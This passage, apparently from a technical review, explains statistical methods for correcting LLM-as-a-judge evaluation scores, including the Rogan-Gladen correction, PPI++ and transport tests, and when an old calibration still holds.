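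They also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set, and the rest gave the true win rate. The intervals contained that rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model, and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. Because the splits were random, the calibration and test data came from the same source, so this result shows only that the correction works when the data haven't changed.

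The correction helped some rankings and harmed others. This table shows how often the estimated order of all six models exactly matched the order from human votes:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correcting all six models with the same sensitivity and specificity can't change their order, so these differences must come from estimating the error rates separately for each model. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right. With small calibration sets, the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias, but with more calibration votes it helped.

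Correction can also make a single score less accurate. If the new model in the running example were right 70% of the time, its raw score would typically be off by about 0.02 and its corrected score by about 0.05, because 70% is close to the judge's break-even point of 75%. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. But the evaluator usually can't tell that a model is near the break-even point without first correcting its score.

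### Other ways to use the human labels

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the judged rate on the test data, so it doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, the judge accepted 120 of the 200 calibration answers and the humans accepted 100, so the average error is +0.10 and the estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The method assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both datasets.

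*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the estimate depends on the judge:

estimate = share correct in calibration set + λ × (judged rate in test data − judged rate in calibration set).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible, so with enough data it is never less precise than using the human labels alone. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the best value is

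λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)],

where m is the size of the calibration set. This is 0.52 in the running example. As Fiedler points out, λ approaches zero when J does, so a useless judge has almost no effect on the estimate. PPI++ assumes that the average of the true label minus λ times the verdict is the same in both datasets, with "correct" counted as 1 and "incorrect" as 0.

The conditional calibration estimator uses the share of truly correct answers among those the judge accepts and among those it rejects. In the calibration set, 90 of the 120 accepted answers were correct (75%), as were 10 of the 80 rejected ones (12.5%). In the test data, the judge accepted 60% of answers and rejected 40%, so the estimated share of correct answers is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. This assumes that both calibration shares also hold in the test data.

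This estimator is convenient when the evaluator has sampled accepted and rejected answers at different rates, because it doesn't need weighting. In the earlier example of uneven sampling, humans found 45 correct answers among 60 accepted ones (again 75%) and 10 among 80 rejected ones (again 12.5%), so the estimate is 0.50. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 0.66 on the same labels if the evaluator forgot to weight them.

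### When the share of correct answers changes

All these methods give 0.50 when the calibration set resembles the test data, but they disagree under label shift. Suppose the 200 calibration answers come from an older model that was right 75% of the time, while the new model is right 50% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both.

The calibration set now has 150 correct answers, of which the judge accepts 135, and 50 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 15. The judge accepts 150 answers in total, the same number as are correct, so its average error is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves the new model's raw score at 0.60. Among the calibration answers, 90% of those accepted and 30% of those rejected are correct, so conditional calibration gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. Sensitivity is still 135/150 and specificity is still 35/50, so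 the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.50.

| Method | Assumed to be the same in both datasets | λ under label shift | Estimate without shift | Estimate under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but judged rate must equal true rate | – | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 |
| Calibration labels alone | Share of correct answers | 0 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| PPI++ | Average of true label minus λ × verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
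| Conditional calibration | Share correct among accepted and among rejected answers | 0.60 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Judge's average error | 1 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 1.67 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.12 |

Every row in the table except the raw score follows the PPI++ formula with a different λ, and Fiedler proves that setting λ to 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. Under label shift, the estimate is off by (1 − λJ) times the gap between the calibration share and the test share. That gap is 25 points here, so prediction-powered inference is off by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. Only λ = 1/J removes this error, but such a large λ also magnifies the noise in the judged rates.

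PPI++ has the narrowest interval of the corrected methods, but its estimate is 18 points too high. Each interval reflects only the sampling error that remains if the method's assumption is true, so it doesn't widen when the assumption is false.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the test share at 50% and varied the calibration share from 25% to 75%. All the alternatives they tested were biased whenever the two shares differed, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

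The Rogan-Gladen correction protects against label shift only. If the judge's sensitivity or specificity is different on the new answers, the corrected score is wrong too.

An evaluator can extend the protection somewhat by correcting different kinds of answers separately, as Lee and colleagues propose. Suppose the earlier judge, which rejects 80% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones, accepts 90% of correct answers of any length. The new model gives 300 short answers, of which 250 are correct, and 700 long ones, of which 250 are also correct. The judge accepts 235 short answers and 405 long ones, so the raw score is 0.64. A single correction with the old specificity of 0.70 gives 0.57. Correcting each group with its own specificity gives 0.83 for the short answers and 0.36 for the long ones, and their weighted average is 0.50, which is the true accuracy. But each group needs its own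 calibration labels, and the method works only for differences that the evaluator has recorded.

### Precision or protection

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. It proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. It also proves that a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the best possible precision when verdicts are right-or-wrong. Both proofs assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same data, and the paper leaves label shift to future work.

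In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ ones.

The paper also compares the methods on Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the calibration set was a random 10% of each dataset, or 41 to 49 votes. Over 1,000 random splits, PPI++ intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage and an average width of 0.27 to 0.30. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly the whole scale. Raw-score intervals had 0% coverage for several combinations of judge and models.

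These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they probably added little to the human votes. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 wide for 49 human votes alone. The comparison is good evidence against using the Rogan-Gladen correction with a weak judge and few labels, but it doesn't show that a weak judge is worth using.

Which method to use depends mainly on where the human labels come from. If they are a random sample of the test data, PPI++ is better because random sampling makes PPI++'s assumption true on average, even if the judge grades the new model's answers quite differently from the old model's. If the labels come from an older dataset with a different share of correct answers, the evaluator needs the Rogan-Gladen correction and separate evidence that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

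### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator who can collect 200 new labels may not need the judge. In the running example, labelling 200 random answers from the new model and ignoring the judge's verdicts would give 0.50 ± 0.07. Using those labels to calibrate the judge and then applying the Rogan-Gladen correction would widen the interval to ±0.10. PPI++ would give just under ±0.06. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 290 of them, so here the judge saves roughly 90 labels.

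Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers and the calibration set is large. The condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J².

In the running example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.42, so the judge fails the condition. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat human labels only if both are above about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the judge beats human labels when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 0.95, that range widens to between 6% and 94%.

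None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Meeting the condition therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the strength of the judge. Newer judges may meet it on more tasks, but the evaluator can check this only with labels from each task.

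This comparison assumes that every label must be newly collected. An evaluator who already has 200 labels from an old model can get an interval of ±0.10 for the new model with no new labels except those used to check that the judge's error rates still hold.

### Dividing labels between correct and incorrect answers

The variance formula also shows which labels are most useful for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Errors in the measured specificity matter more when most test answers are incorrect, and errors in the measured sensitivity matter more when most are correct. For fairly accurate judges, Lee and colleagues derive this approximate rule for the shortest interval:

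incorrect labels / correct labels ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)].

Their procedure begins with a small pilot, for example 10 labels of each kind, to estimate the error rates. It then divides the rest of the budget by the rule. With 200 labels and the running example's judge, the results are:

| True rate | Judged rate | Incorrect labels | Correct labels | Interval with 100 of each | Interval with this division |
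|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 151 | 49 | ±0.14 | ±0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 107 | 93 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 50 | 150 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |

The gain is useful at the extremes but negligible in the middle. The evaluator can't tell which answers are correct before humans have labelled them, so the rule is easiest to follow when there are many labelled answers to choose from, or when an answer key makes wrong ones easy to find. Without weighting, a calibration set assembled this way suits only the Rogan-Gladen correction. The other methods also use the share of correct answers in the set, so the evaluator would have to weight the labels first.

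### Scales with more than two grades

The Rogan-Gladen correction also works for scales with more than two grades, such as "reject" to "accept". The evaluator replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to items that deserve each grade, then inverts it to estimate the true distribution. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade scale for conference papers with a judge that overused the middle grades. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that grade to 312 on average. The correction lowered the average to 265, but the corrected counts varied much more between repetitions than the raw counts did.

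A six-grade table contains 30 separate error rates, so a calibration set of 200 leaves fewer than seven labels for each. If some grades are rare, the evaluator can merge them before making the correction.

### Answers that come in groups

The variance formulas assume that answers are independent. This assumption fails if many questions concern the same document, because a model that misunderstands the document may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between answers in the same group to the variance. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which contains translations of the same mathematics questions.

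When groups are of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same group. Suppose the 1,000 test answers in the running example come from 100 documents with 10 questions each, and the correlation between verdicts is 0.3. The factor is 3.7, and the corrected interval grows from ±0.10 to ±0.13. With the same correlation, 200 human labels from 20 documents carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, so it is better to spread the labels over as many documents as possible.

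Clustered methods can fail when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about equally wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, a clustered method, raised coverage only to 85%.

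The failure was worse on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software repositories. When 40 tasks came from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage. When they came from one, coverage was 0% because there was nothing to resample. Qiu had more success estimating ρ from other data, such as the published results of earlier systems, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). This brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated sets, at least for average scores on single attempts.

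Programs graded the answers in both benchmarks, so Qiu's results are about sampling, not judge errors. The remedy should be easy to adapt for the judged rate, because an evaluator can cheaply get a judge's verdicts on many other documents. Estimating ρ for the judge's errors costs more because it requires human labels.

### Small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true scores. The usual 95% intervals covered the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer questions. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also covered it too rarely in small samples.

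For a single proportion, such as the judge's specificity, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Both take a few lines of code in standard software. If a judge makes no mistakes on 30 incorrect answers, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 0.89 to 1 instead of having zero width. Lee and colleagues add imaginary successes and failures for the same reason when they compute an interval for the corrected score.

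### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions and the judge has the same error rates on both, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Much of the calibration error then cancels out. Fiedler gives the variance as

variance of difference = V/(nJ²) + d² × [specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J⁴,

where d is the raw difference and V is the variance of the question-by-question difference between the two verdicts.

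Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the new model's answers and 54% of an older model's answers to the same 1,000 questions. It accepts only the new model's answer on 160 questions and only the older model's on 100. The corrected difference is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, with an interval of about ±0.06. Treating the verdicts as independent would widen this to ±0.07. Comparing the two corrected scores by eye would be worse, because their intervals, 0.50 ± 0.10 and 0.40 ± 0.11, overlap even though the data clearly favour the new model. The evaluator should report the difference with its own interval.

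This calculation depends heavily on the judge having the same error rates for both models. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise says that a comparison of two models counts as label shift only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. When the error rates differ, dividing by J can magnify a mistake. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large's raw scores wrongly put Gemma about 13 points behind Qwen, and a correction based only on Qwen's labels widened the gap to 33 points.

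### Intervals by resampling

The bootstrap gives an interval without a separate variance formula for each method. It imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the data already in hand. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 of the test verdicts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once, and calculate the judged rate.
2. Separately draw 200 calibration items in the same way, and calculate sensitivity and specificity.
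3. Apply the correction to these new figures and save the result.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Fiedler uses this procedure because the same code can handle differences, percentage changes, and shared or separate calibration sets. The procedure has to match how the evaluator collected the data. If two models answered the same questions, each draw must keep their verdicts on a question together, and if the questions come in groups, each draw must take whole groups. If the evaluator chose exactly 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers, each draw should take 100 from each class. When the judge has graded an item several times, Fiedler averages those verdicts first, because counting each run as a new item would overstate the amount of test data.

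According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average over many questions because the usual formula works just as well. The bootstrap is more useful for corrected scores, which combine several estimates, and *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) adapts it to prediction-powered inference. But it can't make up for too little data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals were too narrow on small samples.

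## Testing whether an old calibration still holds

The Rogan-Gladen correction works on new data only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In the earlier example, the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, while half of the 1,000 answers are still correct. The raw score is 0.70, and correcting it with the old specificity gives 0.67. The 95% interval, 0.57 to 0.76, does not include the true rate of 0.50.

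The other methods also go wrong if they rely on the old calibration set, though by less:

| Method, using the old calibration set | λ | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.63 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Old labels alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

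The last row is right only because the old model happened to be right exactly as often as the new one. Every estimate except the raw score starts from the old share of correct answers and adds λ times the rise in the judged rate. Here that 10-point rise has nothing to do with the model's accuracy, and the Rogan-Gladen correction multiplies it by 1.67. Switching to a formula with a larger λ therefore protects against label shift but makes the estimate more vulnerable to changes in the judge's error rates.

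### Why more verdicts don't help

The judged rate depends on three unknowns: the true share of correct answers, the sensitivity and the specificity. Unlabelled verdicts supply one number, and many combinations fit it. All of these give a judged rate of 0.70:

| True share correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

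Grading a million answers would give the judged rate to within 0.1 points, but every row would still be consistent with that rate. It would also narrow the interval around the incorrect estimate of 0.67.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that something other than label shift has happened. One sign is a raw score lower than the old specificity allows. A judge that gives several grades allows a finer check. Suppose it used to grade 20% of both correct and incorrect answers as "medium". Any mixture of the two should then contain 20% "medium" grades, so if the new data contain 35%, the judge is treating at least one class differently. But the check can't show whether the model got better or worse. It can also miss the most worrying change, in which wrong answers start to look right, because that raises the share of top grades just as a real improvement would. A second judge may not help, since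 a persuasive wrong answer can fool both.

### How a small change becomes a large error

Fiedler derives how far the Rogan-Gladen correction goes wrong when an evaluator applies one model's error rates to another. With each change measured as new minus old, and a large calibration set,

error = [θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity] / old J.

In the running example, this is −0.5 × (−0.2) / 0.6 = +0.17, as before. Dividing by J magnifies every mismatch, and the effect grows as J shrinks. If specificity falls by 5 points and half the answers are correct, the corrected score is about 4 points too high when J is 0.6, 8 points too high when J is 0.3, and 25 points too high when J is 0.1.

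Fiedler's comparison on MMLU-Pro imitates the common situation where an established model already has reference labels and a challenger has none. Qwen 2.5 7B is the established model, and Gemma 3 12B is the challenger. One-third of the questions form the calibration set, and the benchmark's answer key provides the true scores. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The last column uses the same total number of labels as the one before it, but divides them between the two models.

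| Subject | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels only | PPI++, labels for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to +0.133) |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to +0.103) |

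In biology, the interval for the shared correction lies entirely on the wrong side of zero, and most of the error comes from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the formula above predicts that this would make Gemma's corrected score about 46 points too low.

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all four subjects, and the same was true when Gemma 4 31B was the judge. This is partly because the two models were nearly tied, so there was little true difference to recover, and dividing the raw difference by J enlarged its error. A shared correction should do better when the models differ a lot and the judge treats them alike.

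Labels for both models helped in most cases. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead. PPI++ relies mostly on reference labels when J is this low, so the overestimate may come from which questions happened to fall in the calibration third. In law, the raw difference was accurate by luck, because Mistral Large overestimated both models by 39 points and the two errors cancelled.

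Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a correction: J should not be small, and the difference in J between the models should be close to zero. In biology, the second check clearly showed a problem, with a difference of −0.29 and an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In mathematics, both checks looked acceptable, since J was moderate for both models and the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the corrected results showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

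The difference in J can also hide a problem, because it is the sum of the changes in sensitivity and specificity, while the error in the corrected score depends on a weighted difference between them. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. J is unchanged, but a model that is right half the time gets a corrected score of 0.67 instead of 0.50. If sensitivity and specificity both fall by 0.1 instead, J drops by 0.2, but the corrected score is 0.50, as it should be.

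Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma's answers, with an interval from 2 to 10 points. In engineering, its specificity was 16 points lower, with an interval from 7 to 25. Both intervals excluded zero, although the intervals for J included it. Separate comparisons can also miss a problem. With Gemma 4 31B judging mathematics, neither rate differed clearly between the models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

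### The transport test

A more direct approach is to check whether the old calibration gives the right average on the new data. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build their method around such a check, called a transport test. It has five steps:

1. On the old data, fit a map from the judge's score to the reference label, so that each score has an expected label.
2. Draw a random sample of the new model's answers and get reference labels for them.
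3. For each of these answers, subtract the mapped value from the label. The result is the residual.
4. Test whether the mean residual is zero, using a one-sample t-test.
5. If the calibration passes, reuse it. If it fails, fit a new map on labels from the new model, or withhold the model's absolute score.

With right-or-wrong verdicts, the map has two values. In the running example, 75% of accepted answers and 12.5% of rejected ones were correct on the old data, so the map is the same as the conditional calibration estimator. An evaluator can test the Rogan-Gladen correction in the same way, because it assigns 1.17 to each accepted answer and −0.50 to each rejected one, then averages these values.

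The choice of map matters. Suppose humans label 100 of the new model's answers after specificity has fallen to 0.5, and the sample mirrors the full set exactly:

| Verdict and label | Answers | Residual, conditional calibration | Residual, Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 45 | +0.25 | −0.17 |
| Accepted, incorrect | 25 | −0.75 | −1.17 |
| Rejected, correct | 5 | +0.88 | +1.50 |
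| Rejected, incorrect | 25 | −0.13 | +0.50 |
| Mean residual | | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| 95% interval | | −0.15 to +0.03 | −0.31 to −0.03 |

On the same 100 labels, conditional calibration passes the test and the Rogan-Gladen correction fails it. An evaluator who tested conditional calibration but reported the Rogan-Gladen score would miss an error of 17 points.

Pure label shift has the opposite effect. If the new model is right 80% of the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, conditional calibration gives 0.61 and fails by 19 points, but the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.80 and passes. Landesberg and Narayan found this pattern in their own data when they changed the share of wins in the calibration set from about 51% to 30%. Their estimate came out 14 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 1 point on average. A failed transport test therefore shows that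 the conditional calibration map doesn't fit the new data, which can happen even when the judge hasn't changed.

### What the test found

Landesberg and Narayan ran the test on answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and fitted the map on answers from Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary prompt.

| System graded | Difference from the system used for calibration | Result |
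|---|---|---|
| Clone | Different random seed | Pass |
| Changed prompt | Same model, new system prompt | Pass |
| Premium | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Pass |
| Unhelpful | Prompt telling the model to confuse and mislead users | Fail, mean residual −0.31 |

The calibration map scored the unhelpful system 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The system still ranked last, so Landesberg and Narayan keep the ranking and withhold only that system's absolute score.

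The reference labels came from GPT-5, not humans. GPT-5 and the judge also share a developer and graded with the same prompt. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the residuals will be near zero and the test will pass. The documentation for the accompanying software, *CJE*, describes this as a comparison with a reference model, not validation against humans. The systems were also similar, since all five used Llama models and one was a near-copy of the system used for calibration. The results show that the test catches an extreme failure, but not how often a calibration still holds for a new developer's model.

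A second experiment avoids model-written labels by using code, where unit tests determine whether a program works. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the calibration came from programs by GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed their tests. The calibration held for programs by two versions of GPT-4o with other prompts. It failed for programs by GPT-4o-mini (mean residual −0.065) and by a system that wrote buggy code on purpose (−0.280).

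The pass rates suggest that GPT-4o-mini failed because the judge could hardly distinguish working programs from broken ones. This is a simpler explanation than Landesberg and Narayan's, which is that the judge was grading its own programs. Youden's J on code was only 0.05, so the map would predict a pass rate near 87% for almost any system. GPT-4o-mini's true pass rate was 80.9%, and the 6.5-point gap below 87.4% matches the mean residual. The buggy system's true pass rate was 56.0%, or 31.4 points below 87.4%, and the judge's scores captured only about 3 points of that drop.

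The two systems that passed had true rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, so a judge that ignored the programs would also have passed. When a new model is about as good as the old one, a pass is weak evidence that the judge can detect a difference between models. Reporting J alongside the transport test helps keep readers from mistaking a pass for strong evidence of this.

Landesberg and Narayan also describe a warning sign that requires no new labels. If the new model's scores fall outside the range seen in calibration, the map is extrapolating, and they suggest withholding the absolute score when this happens for more than 5% of answers. For the deliberately buggy programs, 31% of scores were below the tenth percentile of GPT-4o's scores, where the map had little data. A calibration can be unsafe to use even without this warning.

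### Why passing is weak evidence

A transport test can pass because the calibration is good or because the sample is too small to reveal that it's bad. With n labels, the smallest error that the test detects in 80% of repetitions (80% power) is about 2.8 × the standard deviation of the residuals / √n. In the running example, that standard deviation is about 0.4 for conditional calibration when the data haven't changed.

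| Fresh labels | Smallest error detected with 80% power | Chance that a map with an error of 0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 76% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 58% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 2% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. That is enough to catch an error like the 0.31 in their Arena data, but too few to catch the errors of a few points that often decide which model looks better. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs even more labels because its residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.65 in the running example. With that correction, 50 labels would be enough to detect an error of 0.26, but an error of 0.05 would take about 1,300.

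These figures treat the old map as fixed, which is right for testing whether that map is accurate on the new data. Testing whether the judge itself has changed is harder, because the map contains sampling error from the 200 old labels. The map's standard error is about 0.03 here, and new labels can't reduce it.

It is easy to read too much into a pass. The page for an early version of the software, also called *Causal Judge Evaluation*, includes sample output with 48 labels, a mean error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. According to the page, a pass means the calibration "is still valid", but this interval is compatible with an error of 5 points, which would matter a great deal to someone comparing two models that are 4 points apart.

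Testing several systems at once can make a bad calibration more likely to pass. Landesberg and Narayan applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of their four systems failed only if its p-value was below 0.0125. The correction reduces false alarms, but with 50 labels and a standard deviation of 0.4, it also raises the smallest error the test can detect with 80% power from 0.16 to 0.19.

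### Fixing a margin beforehand

An equivalence test gives the evaluator a reason to collect more labels, whereas an ordinary significance test rarely rejects the old calibration when the sample is small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest error that would not affect the conclusion, and approves the old calibration only if the whole confidence interval for the mean residual lies within that margin. By convention this is a 90% interval, so a calibration whose error is as large as the margin has at most about a 5% chance of being approved.

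The evaluator should base the margin on the claim being made. If a company will release the new model when it is right at least 60% of the time, and the corrected score is 0.67, an error of 7 points would change the decision. The margin therefore has to be smaller than 7 points. The evaluator should choose it before seeing the residuals. Otherwise, an evaluator whose interval reaches +0.06 may decide after the fact that 7 points is acceptable.

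With a margin of 0.05, the possible results are:

| 90% interval for the mean residual | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 to +0.04 | Any error is probably within the margin | Reuse the old calibration |
| −0.04 to +0.09 | Too uncertain to tell | Collect more labels, or don't rely on the old calibration |
| −0.15 to −0.07 | The error exceeds the margin | Recalibrate, or withhold the absolute score |

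The ordinary test would pass the middle row. It can also fail a calibration that is good enough. With 2,000 labels and a true error of 0.02, which is well within the margin, the test would fail it more than half the time.

Equivalence tests require many labels. If the calibration map is exactly right and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, giving the map an 80% chance of passing requires about 140 labels for a margin of 0.10 and about 550 for a margin of 0.05. If the map has a small error, the test requires more labels.

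The current version of *CJE* partly does this. It takes a decision margin that users fix in advance, and its transport audit can return a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. If a system has no labels of its own, its estimate is marked as resting on a "borrowed calibration", with a warning that the interval doesn't cover the risk that the calibration fails to transfer.

An evaluator who can't get fresh labels can still report how large a change in the judge would overturn the conclusion, so that readers can decide whether such a change is plausible. In an example with made-up data, *CJE* puts a candidate system 0.038 ahead of the current one and notes that a calibration error of the same size would erase the lead. In the running example, the corrected score would fall from 0.67 to 0.60 if the judge's specificity on the new answers were 0.60 instead of 0.70. A 10-point drop in specificity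 is plausible, given the gaps that Fiedler found between two small models.

### Errors that cancel

A mean residual of zero doesn't rule out large errors in parts of the data. Suppose half the new answers are short and half are long, and the old calibration rates the short ones 10 points too low and the long ones 10 points too high. The average error is zero, so the calibration passes the test no matter how many answers are labeled. But any comparison between short and long answers is off by 20 points. If the next model writes long answers 80% of the time, its overall score will be 6 points too high.

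Errors in sensitivity and specificity can cancel too. If both fall by 10 points, the judge in the running example still accepts 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 0.50. The same judge would accept 72% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and the correction would give 0.70. Passing the test on one model is therefore weak support for using the calibration on a more accurate model.

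Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that their test checks only the average, and suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of the judge's score. This requires far more labels than the basic test. Dividing 200 labels among ten bands leaves only 20 in each, enough to detect an error of about 0.25. A more practical approach is to choose two or three groups in advance, such as languages or ranges of length, where the inventory of differences suggests the judge might behave differently. The evaluator should also report the two error rates separately.

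### Correcting each group separately

If the judge grades each kind of answer as it did before and only the mix of kinds has changed, the evaluator can still use the old labels, provided those labels record each answer's kind. One shortcut is to reweight the old error rates to match the new mix, but it is easy to choose the wrong weights.

When a judge's specificity differs between short and long answers, the right weights for averaging it are the shares of short and long answers among the *wrong* answers. In the earlier example with a raw score of 0.64, the judge rejects 80% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones. Of the new model's wrong answers, 90% are long, which gives a specificity of 0.62 and a corrected score of 0.50, the true rate. Weighting by the shares among all answers, 70% of which are long, gives a specificity of 0.66 and a corrected score of 0.54.

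Without fresh labels, the evaluator doesn't know how many of the wrong answers are long. The evaluator can avoid needing that number by correcting the results for long and short answers separately, using each group's own error rates, and then averaging them weighted by each group's share of all answers, which is known.

Correcting each group separately widens the interval, since each group has fewer labels. If the 200 old labels consist of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers of each length, the interval grows from ±0.10 for the single correction to ±0.14. The wider interval is worth accepting here, because the single correction is 7 points too high. Splitting the data into ten groups would leave about ten correct and ten incorrect answers in each, too few to measure either error rate usefully.

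Landesberg and Narayan use a smoother version of the same idea and let their map depend on answer length as well as the judge's score. In the Arena experiment, adding length raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in the systems' absolute scores rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

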